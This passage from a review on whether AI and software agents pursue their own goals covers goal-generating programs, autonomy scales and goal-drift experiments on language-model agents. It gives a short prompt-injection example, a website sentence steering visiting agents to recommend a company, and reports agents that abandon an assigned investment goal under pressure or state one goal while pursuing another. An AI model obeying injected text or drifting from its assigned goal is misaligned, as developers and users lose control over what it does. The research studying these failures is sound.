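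A history of learning also weakens the designer-origin objection. Suppose a law firm and a film studio each use a copy of a file-management program that can learn new goals. After a year, the law firm's copy has learned the goal of indexing each case's documents before trial. The designer never thought of this goal, and the film studio's copy doesn't have it. The designer's choices explain only part of the goal, and the program's own past explains the rest.

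However, the new goal may just be a subgoal. If the program indexes the documents only because its designer made it helpful, the chain of reasons still ends with her choice. The monkey's new goals have the same problem, since it cracks things open to find food. A monkey that kept cracking stones it knew were empty would be a more convincing case, because cracking would no longer be just a means to food. Sloman thought people's subgoals sometimes become ends in this way.

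A history can also be manipulated. Someone could spend years arranging the stamp collector's experiences so that she came to love stamps, instead of changing her brain overnight. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil recognise this problem in chatbots, which can learn from their conversations, but developers monitor this closely and decide what they should learn. If the amount of control others have over what a system learns matters, then the authenticity of its goals seems to be a matter of degree, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold.

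Copying raises a problem that hardly arises for people. If someone duplicates the law firm's program, the copy has the records of a year it never went through, and it will index the same documents for the same recorded reasons. If the goal is the copy's own, then ownership depends on the stored information, not on having lived through the events. But then someone could also make a goal a program's own by inventing the records.

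### Reinforcement learners and language models

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) asks which kinds of training produce agents. In supervised learning, a system trains on inputs paired with the right outputs. In reinforcement learning, it acts, receives rewards and learns to get more of them. Butlin argues that both systems meet the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria for agency, since both learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs. But he counts only reinforcement learners as agents, because their training is sensitive to what their outputs lead to, so they learn to do things now that will put them in a better position later.

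A hypothetical delivery drone shows how reinforcement learning differs from supervised learning. The drone earns one point per delivery and has enough power for one more flight. If it delivers a parcel immediately, it earns one point and is then stranded for the day. If it spends an hour recharging first, it then has time for six deliveries. A reinforcement learner that tries both will come to recharge first, because that earns more points. A supervised learner that copies a human pilot's choices will do whatever the pilot did in similar situations. If the pilot always had a spare battery and never stopped to recharge, the drone won't recharge either and will end up stranded.

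The first drone learned to recharge because of what recharging leads to, so nobody had to give it a motivation of hunger, as Luck and d'Inverno did with their robot. But someone decided to award a point for each delivery, and Barandiaran and colleagues say that researchers shouldn't treat a system as a model of agency if it only optimises a function that someone fixed from outside. If the operator started to award points for flying in circles, further training would make the drone fly in circles, whereas no one can make poison good for a bacterium by changing what it is rewarded for.

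The two positions are compatible if they answer different questions. Butlin's argument supports the claim that the drone acts for the sake of deliveries, but doesn't require the drone to be the source of the standard by which deliveries count as good. Someone can therefore accept that the drone is an agent with goals and still ask whose goals they are.

Butlin's distinction is harder to apply to language models because developers often use both kinds of training on the same model. As van Lier and Muñoz-Gil explain, a language model first learns to predict the next word in a text, and developers may then use reinforcement learning to make it produce answers that people prefer. The first stage has the form of supervised learning. How the distinction applies to the second stage probably depends largely on whether the model is rewarded for single answers or for long tasks in which its early actions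 affect what it can do later.

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil conclude that the language-model systems of 2023 weren't yet agents in the real world. One of their examples is Coscientist, which runs chemical experiments. A person asks it to carry out a certain reaction, and the language model at its centre searches the web, reads the manuals for the laboratory equipment, calculates quantities by writing code and then operates the equipment. It needs little or no further help. But it can use only the four tools that its builders gave it, and it starts afresh after each experiment, so it has no history from which new goals could develop.

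Their other example is a simulated town called Smallville, where language models control the inhabitants. Each character starts with a paragraph about its job, relationships and personality. It stores its experiences as memories, retrieves those that seem relevant, and sometimes summarises them in reflections such as "I like music". Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think these characters fit their model inside the simulation. The researchers who built the town were more cautious and compared them to animated Disney figures, which are believable without being genuine agents.

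In one episode, a character called Isabella invites nine others to a Valentine's Day party, and three of them pass the invitation on. Several characters change their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil count the changed plans as new goals, and in one sense they are, since the guests didn't start the day with them. But Isabella planned the party because the researchers had prompted her to. In Luck and d'Inverno's terms, the guests' goal looks more like an adopted goal that originated with the researchers than one that arose within the town.

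van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggest combining Smallville's memories with Coscientist's access to the real world, and letting the system adapt its tools or write new ones. They expected that systems of this kind might exist by the time their paper appeared, so their verdict on the systems of 2023 doesn't automatically apply to later ones. They also discuss how much the system's opening description should contain. A detailed one could help to align the system with human values, but it might prevent the system from developing as an individual.

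Some people want a threshold for what counts as an agent because calling something an agent changes how people treat it. We rely on a machine, but we may trust an agent to understand why something is wrong. In a symposium report in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, Facal (2026) notes that AI researchers often use the word without implying subjectivity or serious moral responsibility. Someone who hears a program called an "agent" in this sense, and trusts it as they would a colleague, has misunderstood the word.

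In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung (2025) describes a system's agency with a five-part profile rather than a single threshold. The profile covers how goal-directed the system is, how autonomous it is, how far it can directly affect the world, how well it can plan for the long term, and whether it can act for reasons. A program might plan extremely well while taking every goal from its user, and the profile would show both. Dung suggests that such profiles may help people judge when an AI system might seek power and whether its agency contributes to its moral status.

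A profile is more informative than a yes or no, but it doesn't settle whether the goals are the program's own. Two people could agree that a program scores highly on all five parts and that it learned its goals at a law firm. One might still say that the goals aren't its own because nothing is good or bad for the program. The other might reply that people also have many goals, such as finishing a crossword, that are neither good nor bad for them.

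## Programs that set their own goals

The file-management program and most of the other goal-setting machines discussed so far are imaginary, but since the 1990s researchers have built programs that adopt goals nobody asked for at the time. The designers of each program decided some things in advance, such as which goals were possible or what counted as success, and the program worked out the rest.

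### Alarms in a warehouse

Norman and Long (1995) point out in *Alarms* that an agent able to create goals may create far more than it can think about, and that even sorting the urgent ones from the others takes time. They wanted a quick, rough way to sort them, and tested one on a simulated warehouse agent.

The agent gets its goals in two ways. In the first, small monitoring routines watch for events such as a message from a customer. If the message contains an acceptable order, the agent creates the goal of meeting it, and deletes the goal once it has met the order or no longer wants to. The second way involves no reasoning. For example, the goal of restocking some commodity might recur every Thursday because a background process restores it whenever it is missing. Norman and Long point out that nothing in a goal's content or function shows which process produced it.

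Each goal has an alarm, whose intensity rises over time. Suppose a customer will collect some fruit at 5 pm and the order takes two hours to prepare. The alarm should then peak at 3 pm, the last sensible time to start. If the fruit would spoil when packed too early, the alarm might not begin until 11 am. Between those times the intensity rises in a straight line:

intensity = i₀ + (i_max − i₀) × (t − t_start) / (t_peak − t_start),

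where i₀ is the initial intensity, i_max the maximum and t the time now. With an invented i₀ of 2 and i_max of 10, the intensity rises by 2 an hour.

The agent considers a goal only when the goal's alarm reaches a threshold, which is the same for every alarm and rises as the agent gets busier. With a threshold of 6, the agent considers the fruit order at 1 pm. With a threshold of 8, it waits until 2 pm, and with a threshold of 11 it ignores the order. Existing commitments make the agent consider a goal sooner. If it has already committed an hour to other work, it treats the time as an hour later than it is, so with a threshold of 6 it considers the fruit order at noon.

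An alarm's maximum intensity reflects the importance of its goal. In one of Norman and Long's examples, the hero Dudley is hungry at lunchtime while Nell lies tied to a railway track with a train approaching. Both alarms are near their maximum, but the maximum for saving Nell is much higher.

This mechanism determines when a goal gets attention and has little to do with what the goal is. Customers supply the orders, and the restocking goal repeats. Luck and colleagues mention alarms as one of several mechanisms that could fill in the details of their abstract account of motivation.

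In *Agent Autonomy Through the 3M Motivational Taxonomy*, Munroe and Luck (2004) tried to specify which motivations an agent needs. They argue that three kinds, domain, social and constraint motivations, are enough for autonomy in all the main aspects of an agent's activity. For the warehouse agent, these might be keeping the shelves full, staying on good terms with customers and not overspending. Motivational cues, which are features of the environment that signal an important situation, can change how much influence a motivation has. An empty shelf could be such a cue.

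### Goal-driven autonomy

A schedule and message handlers can't deal with a situation that the agent's plans don't cover. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) describes an agent designed for such situations, ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events). It controls a ship in the TAO Sandbox, a simulator that the US Navy uses to train officers in anti-submarine warfare.

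Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011), in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*, describe the process in detail. A planner receives the current state and a goal, and returns a list of actions together with what the agent should expect to observe after each one. A controller then carries out four tasks as the plan runs. Suppose the ship is carrying cargo to a port:

1. *Detect a discrepancy.* The controller compares what it observes with what the plan predicted, and finds signs of a storm that the plan didn't mention.
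2. *Explain it.* It forms a hypothesis about the cause, in this case that a storm is approaching.
3. *Formulate a goal.* Given the explanation and the current state, it creates the goal that the ship be sheltered.
4. *Manage the goals.* It adds the new goal to the pending ones, changes or deletes others if necessary, and chooses which goal to give the planner next.

Sheltering could be a subgoal of delivering the cargo, since the ship can't deliver it if it sinks. But when another vessel gets into trouble in the same scenario, ARTUE adopts the goal of rescuing the people on it. The rescue delays the delivery and doesn't contribute to it, so it isn't a subgoal of the original task. Powell and colleagues contrast this with architectures that obtain every goal by breaking down a few top-level ones, an approach they consider restrictive.

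The 2010 experiment used three scenarios. In Scouting, the ship is identifying nearby vessels when a submarine attacks, which adds the goal of finding and destroying the submarine. The storm and rescue come from the second, Iceberg. In SubHunt, the ship looks for a submarine and also has to clear the mines the submarine lays. The comparison conditions included PLAN1, which planned only once, and REPLAN, which made new plans but always for the original goal. Molineaux and colleagues report that ARTUE performed well and that each of its components was necessary to the result.

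REPLAN is the more informative comparison. An agent that never changes its plan will struggle when a storm arrives. REPLAN can sail round the storm, but it can't decide to rescue anyone because it has no way of adding that goal. In *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations*, Klenk, Molineaux and Aha (2012) likewise hold that an intelligent agent should adapt when its goals need revision. In their tests, which added a second strategy game, the agent with a goal reasoner did better than agents that planned once or replanned for the initial goal.

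ARTUE's new goals come from rules that an expert wrote. Each rule, or "principle", describes a kind of situation, the goal to form in it and how important that goal is. Similarly, a ship's captain might have standing orders to help any vessel in distress. Whoever gave the orders decided in advance that the ship should carry out rescues, but didn't ask for any particular one. Powell and colleagues say that ARTUE can't respond to a situation for which it has no rule.

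### Learning which goal to choose

Powell and colleagues therefore built T-ARTUE, which learns its goals from an expert instead of starting with the rules. It stores each situation along with the goal the expert chose. When something unexpected happens, it finds the most similar stored situation and uses the goal stored with it. The less similar the best match is, the more likely T-ARTUE is to ask the expert.

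At first the program can't distinguish relevant details from irrelevant ones. It may learn to seek shelter when there are signs of a storm *and* a helicopter is at a certain position. After several storms, it can propose a more general rule for the expert to confirm, such as seeking shelter at any sign of a storm. The expert can also review a finished trial and point out mistakes.

The researchers ran 30 training trials in each of two scenarios, Sub Hunt and Iceberg, and repeated the procedure ten times, with software standing in for the expert. T-ARTUE reached 90 per cent of the performance of ARTUE's handwritten rules after 5 trials in Sub Hunt and 15 in Iceberg. It asked an average of 26.9 questions per repetition in Sub Hunt and 11.2 in Iceberg. When the expert corrected fewer of its mistakes, T-ARTUE learned more slowly but performed almost as well in the end. With no corrections, it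 sometimes failed catastrophically because it had made an early mistake that it couldn't fix by asking questions.

T-ARTUE's designers no longer have to write the rules, but the expert's choices still determine which goals are right. The expert can choose only kinds of goal that the planner accepts, and T-ARTUE succeeds to the extent that its choices match the expert's preferences. It extends those preferences to situations the expert hasn't seen. A trainee who learns from an experienced captain does something similar, though the trainee may eventually conclude that the captain is wrong, which T-ARTUE can't do.

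### Whether an agent needs a separate goal-setter

McKenney and Ruml (2023) argue in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA* that a good planner doesn't need separate steps for formulating and managing goals. They don't consider it enough that ARTUE gets worse without its goal-reasoning component, because a different design without that component might do better. An engine likewise stops working without its carburettor, but fuel injection might be better.

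A simulated Navy ship protects cargo ships from hidden submarines. It has no list of goals, only the aim of keeping its total penalty low. The designers set the penalties at 1 for moving, 20 when a submarine damages a cargo ship, 80 when it destroys one, and 10 and 40 when it does the same to the Navy ship.

The program uses a method called hindsight optimization. It generates many hypothetical worlds that fit what it has observed, with submarines in different places. For each available action, it works out the best way to continue in each world, and then chooses the action with the best average score.

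A simplified example with one move shows how this can replace a rule. Suppose that, in 30 imagined worlds, a submarine hits a cargo ship in 6 if the Navy ship stays where it is, but in only 1 if it moves closer. The average costs are

- staying: (6 × 20) / 30 = 4
- moving: 1 + (1 × 20) / 30 ≈ 1.67

so the ship moves. If there are no submarines in any of the imagined worlds, staying costs 0 and moving costs 1, so the ship stays. McKenney and Ruml observed just this in one run. The ship believed that there were no submarines and stayed still until two cargo ships came under attack at once, after which it started to defend them. In other runs it patrolled, although nobody had given it the goal of patrolling or a rule for doing so.

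They tested the planner in 200 random worlds, each a seven-by-seven grid with four cargo ships and one to three submarines. It had lower costs than a ship that stayed still, one that moved at random, one that patrolled a fixed rectangle (similar to PLAN1) and one that went to the aid of cargo ships under attack (similar to REPLAN). Only a version that could see every submarine did better. A version that planned for possible submarines but never learned from its observations also did far better than the simple patrols, so a large part of the benefit came simply from considering possible attacks.

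McKenney and Ruml say that their approach works just as well as goal-driven autonomy, but they didn't test ARTUE. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that a planner with a single table of costs can produce behaviour that looks like choosing and switching goals.

A program's generated goals may not be written down anywhere. ARTUE has an explicit list of goals, but an expert wrote a rule for each of them. The Navy ship has no such list, but it patrols even though nobody had thought of patrolling. In Luck and d'Inverno's terms, low cost looks more like a motivation, such as greed, than a goal, because the ship never finishes keeping costs low. On that reading, the ship is arguably more autonomous than ARTUE, even though its program is simpler.

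### Autotelic learning

The Navy ship's costs define which outcomes are bad. In another line of research, programs choose what to practise, and the practice doesn't have to serve an outside task. Researchers call these programs *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "goal". They describe the learning as intrinsically motivated because the reason for choosing a goal comes from the learning itself.

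An autotelic learner needs a *goal space* (the set of goals it can choose from), a *sampling rule* for choosing one, and a *reward function* that determines whether it has reached the goal. For example, a robot arm might choose a position on a table and try to push a block there. It receives a reward of 1 if the block ends up close enough and 0 otherwise, uses the result to improve, then picks another position. One program learns to reach all the goals, taking the chosen goal as an input, so what it learns about one position can help with others.

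Choosing goals at random wastes a lot of practice on things that the arm can already do or will never do. Choosing the goals with the lowest success rates is worse, because it favours the impossible ones. A common solution is to choose goals on which the learner's success rate is changing. The *learning progress* for a goal g is

LP(g) = |recent success rate − earlier success rate|,

and the learner chooses g with probability

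P(g) = ε/n + (1 − ε) × LP(g) / (sum of LP over all goals),

where n is the number of goals and ε is the share of attempts that it spreads evenly over them. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2019), in *CURIOUS*, used a rule of this form to choose between kinds of goal for a simulated robot arm. Some of the blocks were out of its reach, so it could have wasted its practice on them.

In an example with invented numbers, the arm has tried each of three goals 40 times, and it compares the last 20 attempts at each goal with the 20 before. ε is 0.3.

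| Goal | Earlier successes | Recent successes | Learning progress | Chance of choosing it next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block (mastered) | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Lift a table that is bolted down (impossible) | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Stack two blocks (improving) | 4 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0.25 | 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 |

The arm spends most of its time stacking. Once it succeeds every time, its progress on stacking falls to zero and it goes back to choosing evenly until something changes. (The formula can't be used when every goal's progress is zero, so the program needs a separate rule for that case.)

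The formula uses the size of the change, not its direction, so that the arm returns to tasks it is forgetting. If its success at pushing fell from 20 to 14 while stacking was still improving as above, pushing would have a learning progress of 0.3 and the arm would choose it 48 per cent of the time.

Luck can also look like progress. Suppose a fourth goal is for a tossed coin to land heads. The arm might succeed in 9 of 20 tosses and then 12 of the next 20, which gives a learning progress of 0.15 for something it can't learn. Longer comparison periods reduce this problem but make the arm slower to detect real improvement.

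The small share of even choices lets the arm detect when an impossible goal becomes possible. The arm treats the table as impossible to lift only because it has tried and failed. If someone unbolted the table, an arm with ε = 0 would never detect the change, because it would never try to lift the table again.

### Inventing goals through language

In these examples, the designers list the possible goals or define the space that contains them, so the fixed-store objection to Luck and d'Inverno's agents applies here too. Language offers a way round it, because someone who understands "paint the door" and "open the gate" can also understand "paint the gate".

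*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch, Lair and colleagues, 2020) presents IMAGINE, a program that controls a simple body in a two-dimensional world of animals, plants, furniture and supplies. A simulated partner watches the program and describes what it has done, such as grasping a red cat. The program treats these descriptions as goals to try to achieve again. It also learns from them to judge whether a description is true, so it can reward itself when the partner is absent.

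Later the program makes up new goals by swapping words that have appeared in similar sentences. Some of the new sentences describe things it can do, and others describe things that are impossible in its world. Programs that practised imagined goals explored more than programs that didn't, and they did better on descriptions that were new to them.

The program had learned to make animals grow by bringing them food or water, but the partner never described a plant growing. When first given the goal of growing a plant, the program brought either food or water, although plants in this world need water. After imagining the goal and practising it, the program learned to bring water, because it had learned what "grow" meant and could detect that food didn't work. The program made up the goal, chose when to pursue it, and judged the result by a standard it had learned. But all its words came from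 the partner, and the designers wrote the method for swapping one word for another.

Language models start with a much larger vocabulary. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) connected the language model GPT-4 to Minecraft, a building and survival game. GPT-4 proposed a task suited to the player's situation and past achievements, wrote a program to carry it out, and checked whether it had succeeded. Voyager kept the programs that worked and reused them in later tasks. It obtained 3.3 times as many different items as earlier methods. When the researchers had tasks chosen at random instead, the number of items fell by 93 per cent, so choosing suitable goals mattered.

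Nobody told Voyager when to make a stone pickaxe, but the researchers' instructions gave GPT-4 the ultimate aim of discovering as many different things as possible. GPT-4 had presumably also been trained on a great deal of writing about Minecraft, including players' advice on what to make first. Most of the tasks, though new to Voyager, were probably familiar to the people who wrote that advice.

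A learner can't practically keep a separate success rate for each of thousands of goals stated in words, since it may try most of them only once or never. In *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2025), a language-model agent learns to predict its own success from the wording of a goal, so progress on one goal changes its estimate for similar ones. This was the only method in the comparison that let the agent fully master a large and changing set of goals, which the researchers supplied.

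Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) let a language model write its own exercises in *Absolute Zero*. The model invents short programming puzzles, tries to solve them, and trains on the results. A Python interpreter checks the answers. For inventing a puzzle, the model receives a reward of

1 − success rate,

except that the reward is 0 if it always fails or always succeeds. Applied to the robot arm, this rule would give nothing for pushing the block or lifting the bolted table. Stacking, with a recent success rate of 0.45, would earn 0.55. It resembles learning progress in avoiding the extremes, but it measures difficulty instead of improvement. A puzzle that the model solves one time in eight earns 0.875 even if the model never gets any better at it.

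The model improved at programming and mathematics without any exercises written by people. But it had already been trained on human text, and the designers chose the kinds of puzzle and the reward.

### What the designers fixed

The systems differ in how much their designers left open:

| System | Possible goals | Rule for choosing | Test of success | What the system produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
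| Warehouse agent | Designers, with orders from customers | Designers' alarms and threshold | Designers | The time at which it took up each goal |
| ARTUE | Designers | An expert's rules | Designers | Explanations of events, and particular goals that fit the rules |
| T-ARTUE | Designers | Learned from an expert | Agreement with the expert | Generalisations of the expert's choices |
| Navy ship with costs | No explicit list | Designers' rule of lowest average cost | Designers' costs | Patrolling and changes of priority |
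| Robot arm in CURIOUS | Designers | Designers' learning-progress rule | Designers | The order of practice, and the skills |
| IMAGINE | Sentences built from a partner's words | Designers | Learned from the partner's descriptions | New goals, and a way of judging them |
| Voyager | Anything GPT-4 could propose in the game | GPT-4, following the designers' stated aim | GPT-4's own check | Tasks, and programs for them |
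| *Absolute Zero* | Puzzles of the designers' chosen kinds | Designers' reward for difficulty | A Python interpreter | The puzzles, and the ability to solve them |

The range of goals, shown in the first column, has widened the most. A program can now pursue a goal that its designers never listed and might not have thought of, which answers one version of the complaint that programs only select from a menu. In IMAGINE and Voyager, the program even helps create its own test of success. The rule for choosing goals has changed less. In every row, people supplied either the rule or the choices or aim from which the system derived it.

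For Luck and d'Inverno, this need not matter, because a drive towards learning progress could be one of the arm's innate motivations. The drive's strength for each activity varies with experience, and it leads the arm to adopt particular goals. The arm can therefore reasonably be called an autonomous agent in their sense. Someone who accepts the designer-origin objection will reply that the arm's curiosity belongs to whoever wrote the formula. The experiments can't settle that dispute, because both sides agree on what the arm does and on who wrote the formula.

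While the arm is trying to stack two blocks, it adjusts its movements whenever a block slips, so stacking is clearly its goal for that attempt. But it never protects a finished stack, and when its success rate stops changing, it mostly turns to something else. Stacking would also count as a subgoal under Kenton and colleagues' test, because the arm would stop favouring it if it no longer affected the arm's learning progress. Despite the name "autotelic", then, each goal the arm chooses is a means to learning, which is the only thing it pursues for its own sake.

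A child who stacks blocks may also be practising, and may lose interest once it becomes easy. But some children come to care about the tower and object when somebody knocks it down. A program would be closer to these children if a goal it had adopted for practice began to guide its choices after the practice had stopped teaching it anything. Sloman describes a similar change in people, who come to value some subgoals as ends. None of the sampling rules here is designed to produce that change, and most of them make it less likely because they move the learner to another goal once it has nothing left to learn.

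## Whose goals language-model agents pursue

Companies build most language-model agents to pursue goals that people give them, unlike autotelic programs, which choose their own. Such an agent is a language model plus ordinary software that lets the model use tools, like a web browser, and returns the results as text. Its goals also arrive as text. The developer writes a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model receives before anything else, and then a user types a request.

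### What current definitions and scales measure

The word "agent" still has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare two leading AI companies' definitions in *Defining AI Agents*. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic describes them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". OpenAI's definition is close to Luck and d'Inverno's idea that an agent serves somebody's goal. Anthropic's definition is about the choice of means, which Castelfranchi and Falcone call executive autonomy. A system could meet both definitions without ever generating a goal of its own.

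Lassiter and Bent sort existing tests of agents into five categories: interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. Goal-directed behaviour covers the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives, so it groups systems that form their own objectives with systems that only understand other people's. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 works, similarly treats "autonomous goal-pursuit" as the ability to complete a complex task independently.

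In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They describe how agents at five levels of autonomy would handle the same request, from a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | What happens to the request |
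|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads the work but asks the user which literature to explore further |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only for approval or for help with an obstacle, such as a login screen |
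| 5 | Observer | The agent writes the whole report, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues' scale measures how independently an agent works after it receives a request. At every level, the economic question comes from the user, defined as whoever issues the initial request, whether a person or another agent. The scale therefore doesn't cover agents that start without a request.

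At level 5, the user chooses the goal but can't change it afterward, so two accounts of ownership disagree about whose goal it is. If ownership depends on where the goal came from, it is still the user's. But if an agent owns any goal that nobody else can replace, the goal becomes the agent's as soon as the user submits it, which seems strange.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates agents on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. The autonomy scale runs from A.0 to A.5 and depends on how much direction and oversight the agent needs. A Waymo driverless taxi gets A.4, even though the passenger chooses the destination, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets A.3.

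Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate goal complexity on a separate scale, from GC.0 to GC.5. Something at GC.0 has no goal, and they agree with Luck and d'Inverno that it isn't an agent. Only the top level concerns where goals come from. An agent at GC.5 can also "generate its own goal structures in an unbounded way", and none of the four systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate reaches this level. GC.5 doesn't measure the origin of goals alone, because it also requires every ability at the lower levels. A program that generated one simple goal and pursued it directly would be rated GC.1, the same as a program that received that goal from a user.

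Newer frameworks also measure independence. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels to help organisations rate the risks of agents they build. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines its own five levels by how people and AI share control. Rating an agent "fully autonomous" on one of these scales doesn't identify whose goal it is pursuing. Measuring independence still makes sense for risk managers, because an unsupervised agent can do damage whoever chose its goal.

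### One request, from the developer to a helper agent

Suppose a company offers a level 4 research agent. Its system prompt tells it to answer research questions, cite its sources and spend no money. A user asks about the economic impact of generative AI. The agent decides it needs employment figures and asks a second agent to extract them from a government dataset. The second agent finds that the file is damaged and looks for another copy.

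| Goal | Who had it first | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Answer research questions, with sources | The developer | The main agent adopts it |
| Explain the economic impact of generative AI | The user | The main agent adopts it |
| Find out how employment has changed | The main agent | Only a means to the report |
| Extract the employment figures | The main agent | A means for the main agent, but an adopted goal for the helper |
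| Find an undamaged copy of the file | The helper | Only a means to the figures |

The user didn't ask for the last three goals and may never hear about them. They are still subgoals, because the agents would have no reason to pursue them if the user no longer wanted the report and both agents had been told.

The fourth goal has a different status for each agent. Feng and colleagues allow for this, since an agent can be another agent's user while having a user of its own. If the helper asks which years the main agent needs, the helper doesn't become the main agent's user, because it didn't make the initial request.

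In Luck and d'Inverno's framework, the user, the main agent and the helper form an engagement chain if neither agent has motivations. But developers train language models to be helpful and to refuse certain requests. If these tendencies count as motivations, both agents are autonomous, and the example contains two acts of cooperation instead of an engagement chain. The same difficulty arose with the Contract Net's nodes. Under either description, the user had the research goal first.

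Castelfranchi's first condition for autonomy, that outsiders influence an agent's goals only through its beliefs, is harder for these agents to meet. A language model receives both instructions and information as text. Suppose the website with the dataset contains a sentence telling visiting agents to recommend a certain company. A human researcher would treat this as a fact about the website, but a model might treat it as part of its task. Researchers are trying to make models follow an *instruction hierarchy*, in which some sources of instructions take priority over others.

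### Drift from an assigned goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep pursuing a goal from the system prompt when other text pushes them towards a different one. Each agent managed investments for a fictional fund. In one version, the system prompt told it to minimise its portfolio companies' carbon emissions. The agent had to choose between stocks that were good for this goal and ones that were good for profit. It then received emails and news articles containing pressure to pursue profit but no direct instruction to change its goal. The researchers also ran the test with the two goals reversed.

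They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, using 20 random seeds. The main drift score is the share of its available budget that the agent puts into the right stocks without the pressure, minus the share it puts into them under pressure. If the share falls from 80 per cent to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2.

When the system prompt only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. The scores fell sharply when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the alternative completely. This suggests that some of the drift came from how the models interpreted a short instruction. A human fund manager who received many worried letters might also conclude that the client cared about more than profit.

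Arike and colleagues found that messages appealing to helpfulness, for example towards pension funds, worked better than blunt demands for a change. Training to be helpful may therefore have affected which goal the agents pursued. It could have given them a motivation, in Luck and d'Inverno's sense, that favoured adopting the senders' goal, or a habit of agreeing with whoever seems to need help.

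Another experiment tested for what Arike and colleagues call *intrinsification*, in which a system adopts a means as a permanent objective. Sloman had described this change in people. The system prompt told the agents to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, and then to minimise emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept buying the right stocks even after 64 rounds, though in the hardest version it sometimes failed to sell a few of the old ones.

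When the researchers replaced the profit-making phase with a meaningless message of the same length, most drift scores were much lower, so the amount of text after the original instruction didn't explain the drift by itself. They then replaced the agents' own earlier replies with random strings. The more random strings an agent had in its history, the worse it usually did afterwards.

These agents were probably continuing the pattern in their context rather than acting on a new preference for random strings. An agent that keeps holding profitable stocks may also be continuing a pattern. Arike and colleagues call the evidence for this explanation suggestive, since most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

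### Newer models and inherited drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the stock-trading experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The new runs used ten random seeds and the more explicit kind of prompt. Over 30 rounds of pressure, the newer models showed almost no drift, while GPT-4o mini still drifted.

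The researchers then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 rounds before giving its whole history to another model, which managed the fund for ten more. The system prompt still stated the original goal. They also ran two other tests. In one, they changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 rounds, without announcing the change. In the other, the user directly contradicted the system prompt from the start. Four of the models show how differently these tests could turn out:

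| Model | After taking over from a drifting agent | After the system prompt changes | When the user contradicts the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returns to the original goal | Switches to the new goal | Follows the system prompt in every run |
| Qwen3-235B | Continues the drift | Keeps the old goal | Follows the system prompt more often than most models |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (standard) | Continues the drift | Switches to the new goal | Usually follows the user |
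| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | Identifies the right goal but struggles to pursue it | Switches to the new goal | Follows the system prompt more often than the standard version |

("Thinking" versions write out reasoning before they act.)

The columns agree less than we would expect if each model simply had the developer's goal or didn't. Qwen3-235B did fairly well at putting the developer before the user, but kept pursuing the developer's old goal after the developer had changed it. Gemini followed the change but usually followed the user over the developer when the two conflicted. The source of the latest instruction, the wording of the prompt and the earlier record all affected what the agents did, by amounts that differed between models.

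An agent can also state one goal while pursuing another. In another test, models took over from GPT-4o mini ten rounds after the goal had switched from minimising emissions to maximising profit. Several identified the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the environmental stocks they had inherited.

Misread instructions also explain part of this. Menon and colleagues compared a prompt that explicitly required the agent to use its entire budget, including stocks it already held, with one without that requirement. GPT-5-mini consistently followed the goal perfectly under the explicit prompt but struggled to do so under the vaguer one. If an agent keeps its old stocks because it thinks it is allowed to, it isn't pursuing a rival goal.

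The results also depend on the task. When models prioritised patients in a simulated emergency room, most recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini, and only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably under continued pressure. Developers have since released stronger models, so these rankings may be out of date. But the experiment shows that resisting persuasion and resisting a bad example are different abilities.

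### Agents left without a task

In these experiments someone always assigned a goal. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told agents that they had "no external task" and could do what they wanted. Each agent worked for ten cycles, and its final response in one cycle became a note to itself in the next. Outside the conversation, it could only store memories and message a human operator. Szeider ran six models three times each: GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

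The 18 runs fell into three groups:

- In seven runs, the agents planned and carried out projects. These included every run with GPT-5 and o3.
- In four runs, they devised experiments on their own behaviour. A Gemini agent predicted the first thing it would do in its next cycle, and was wrong.
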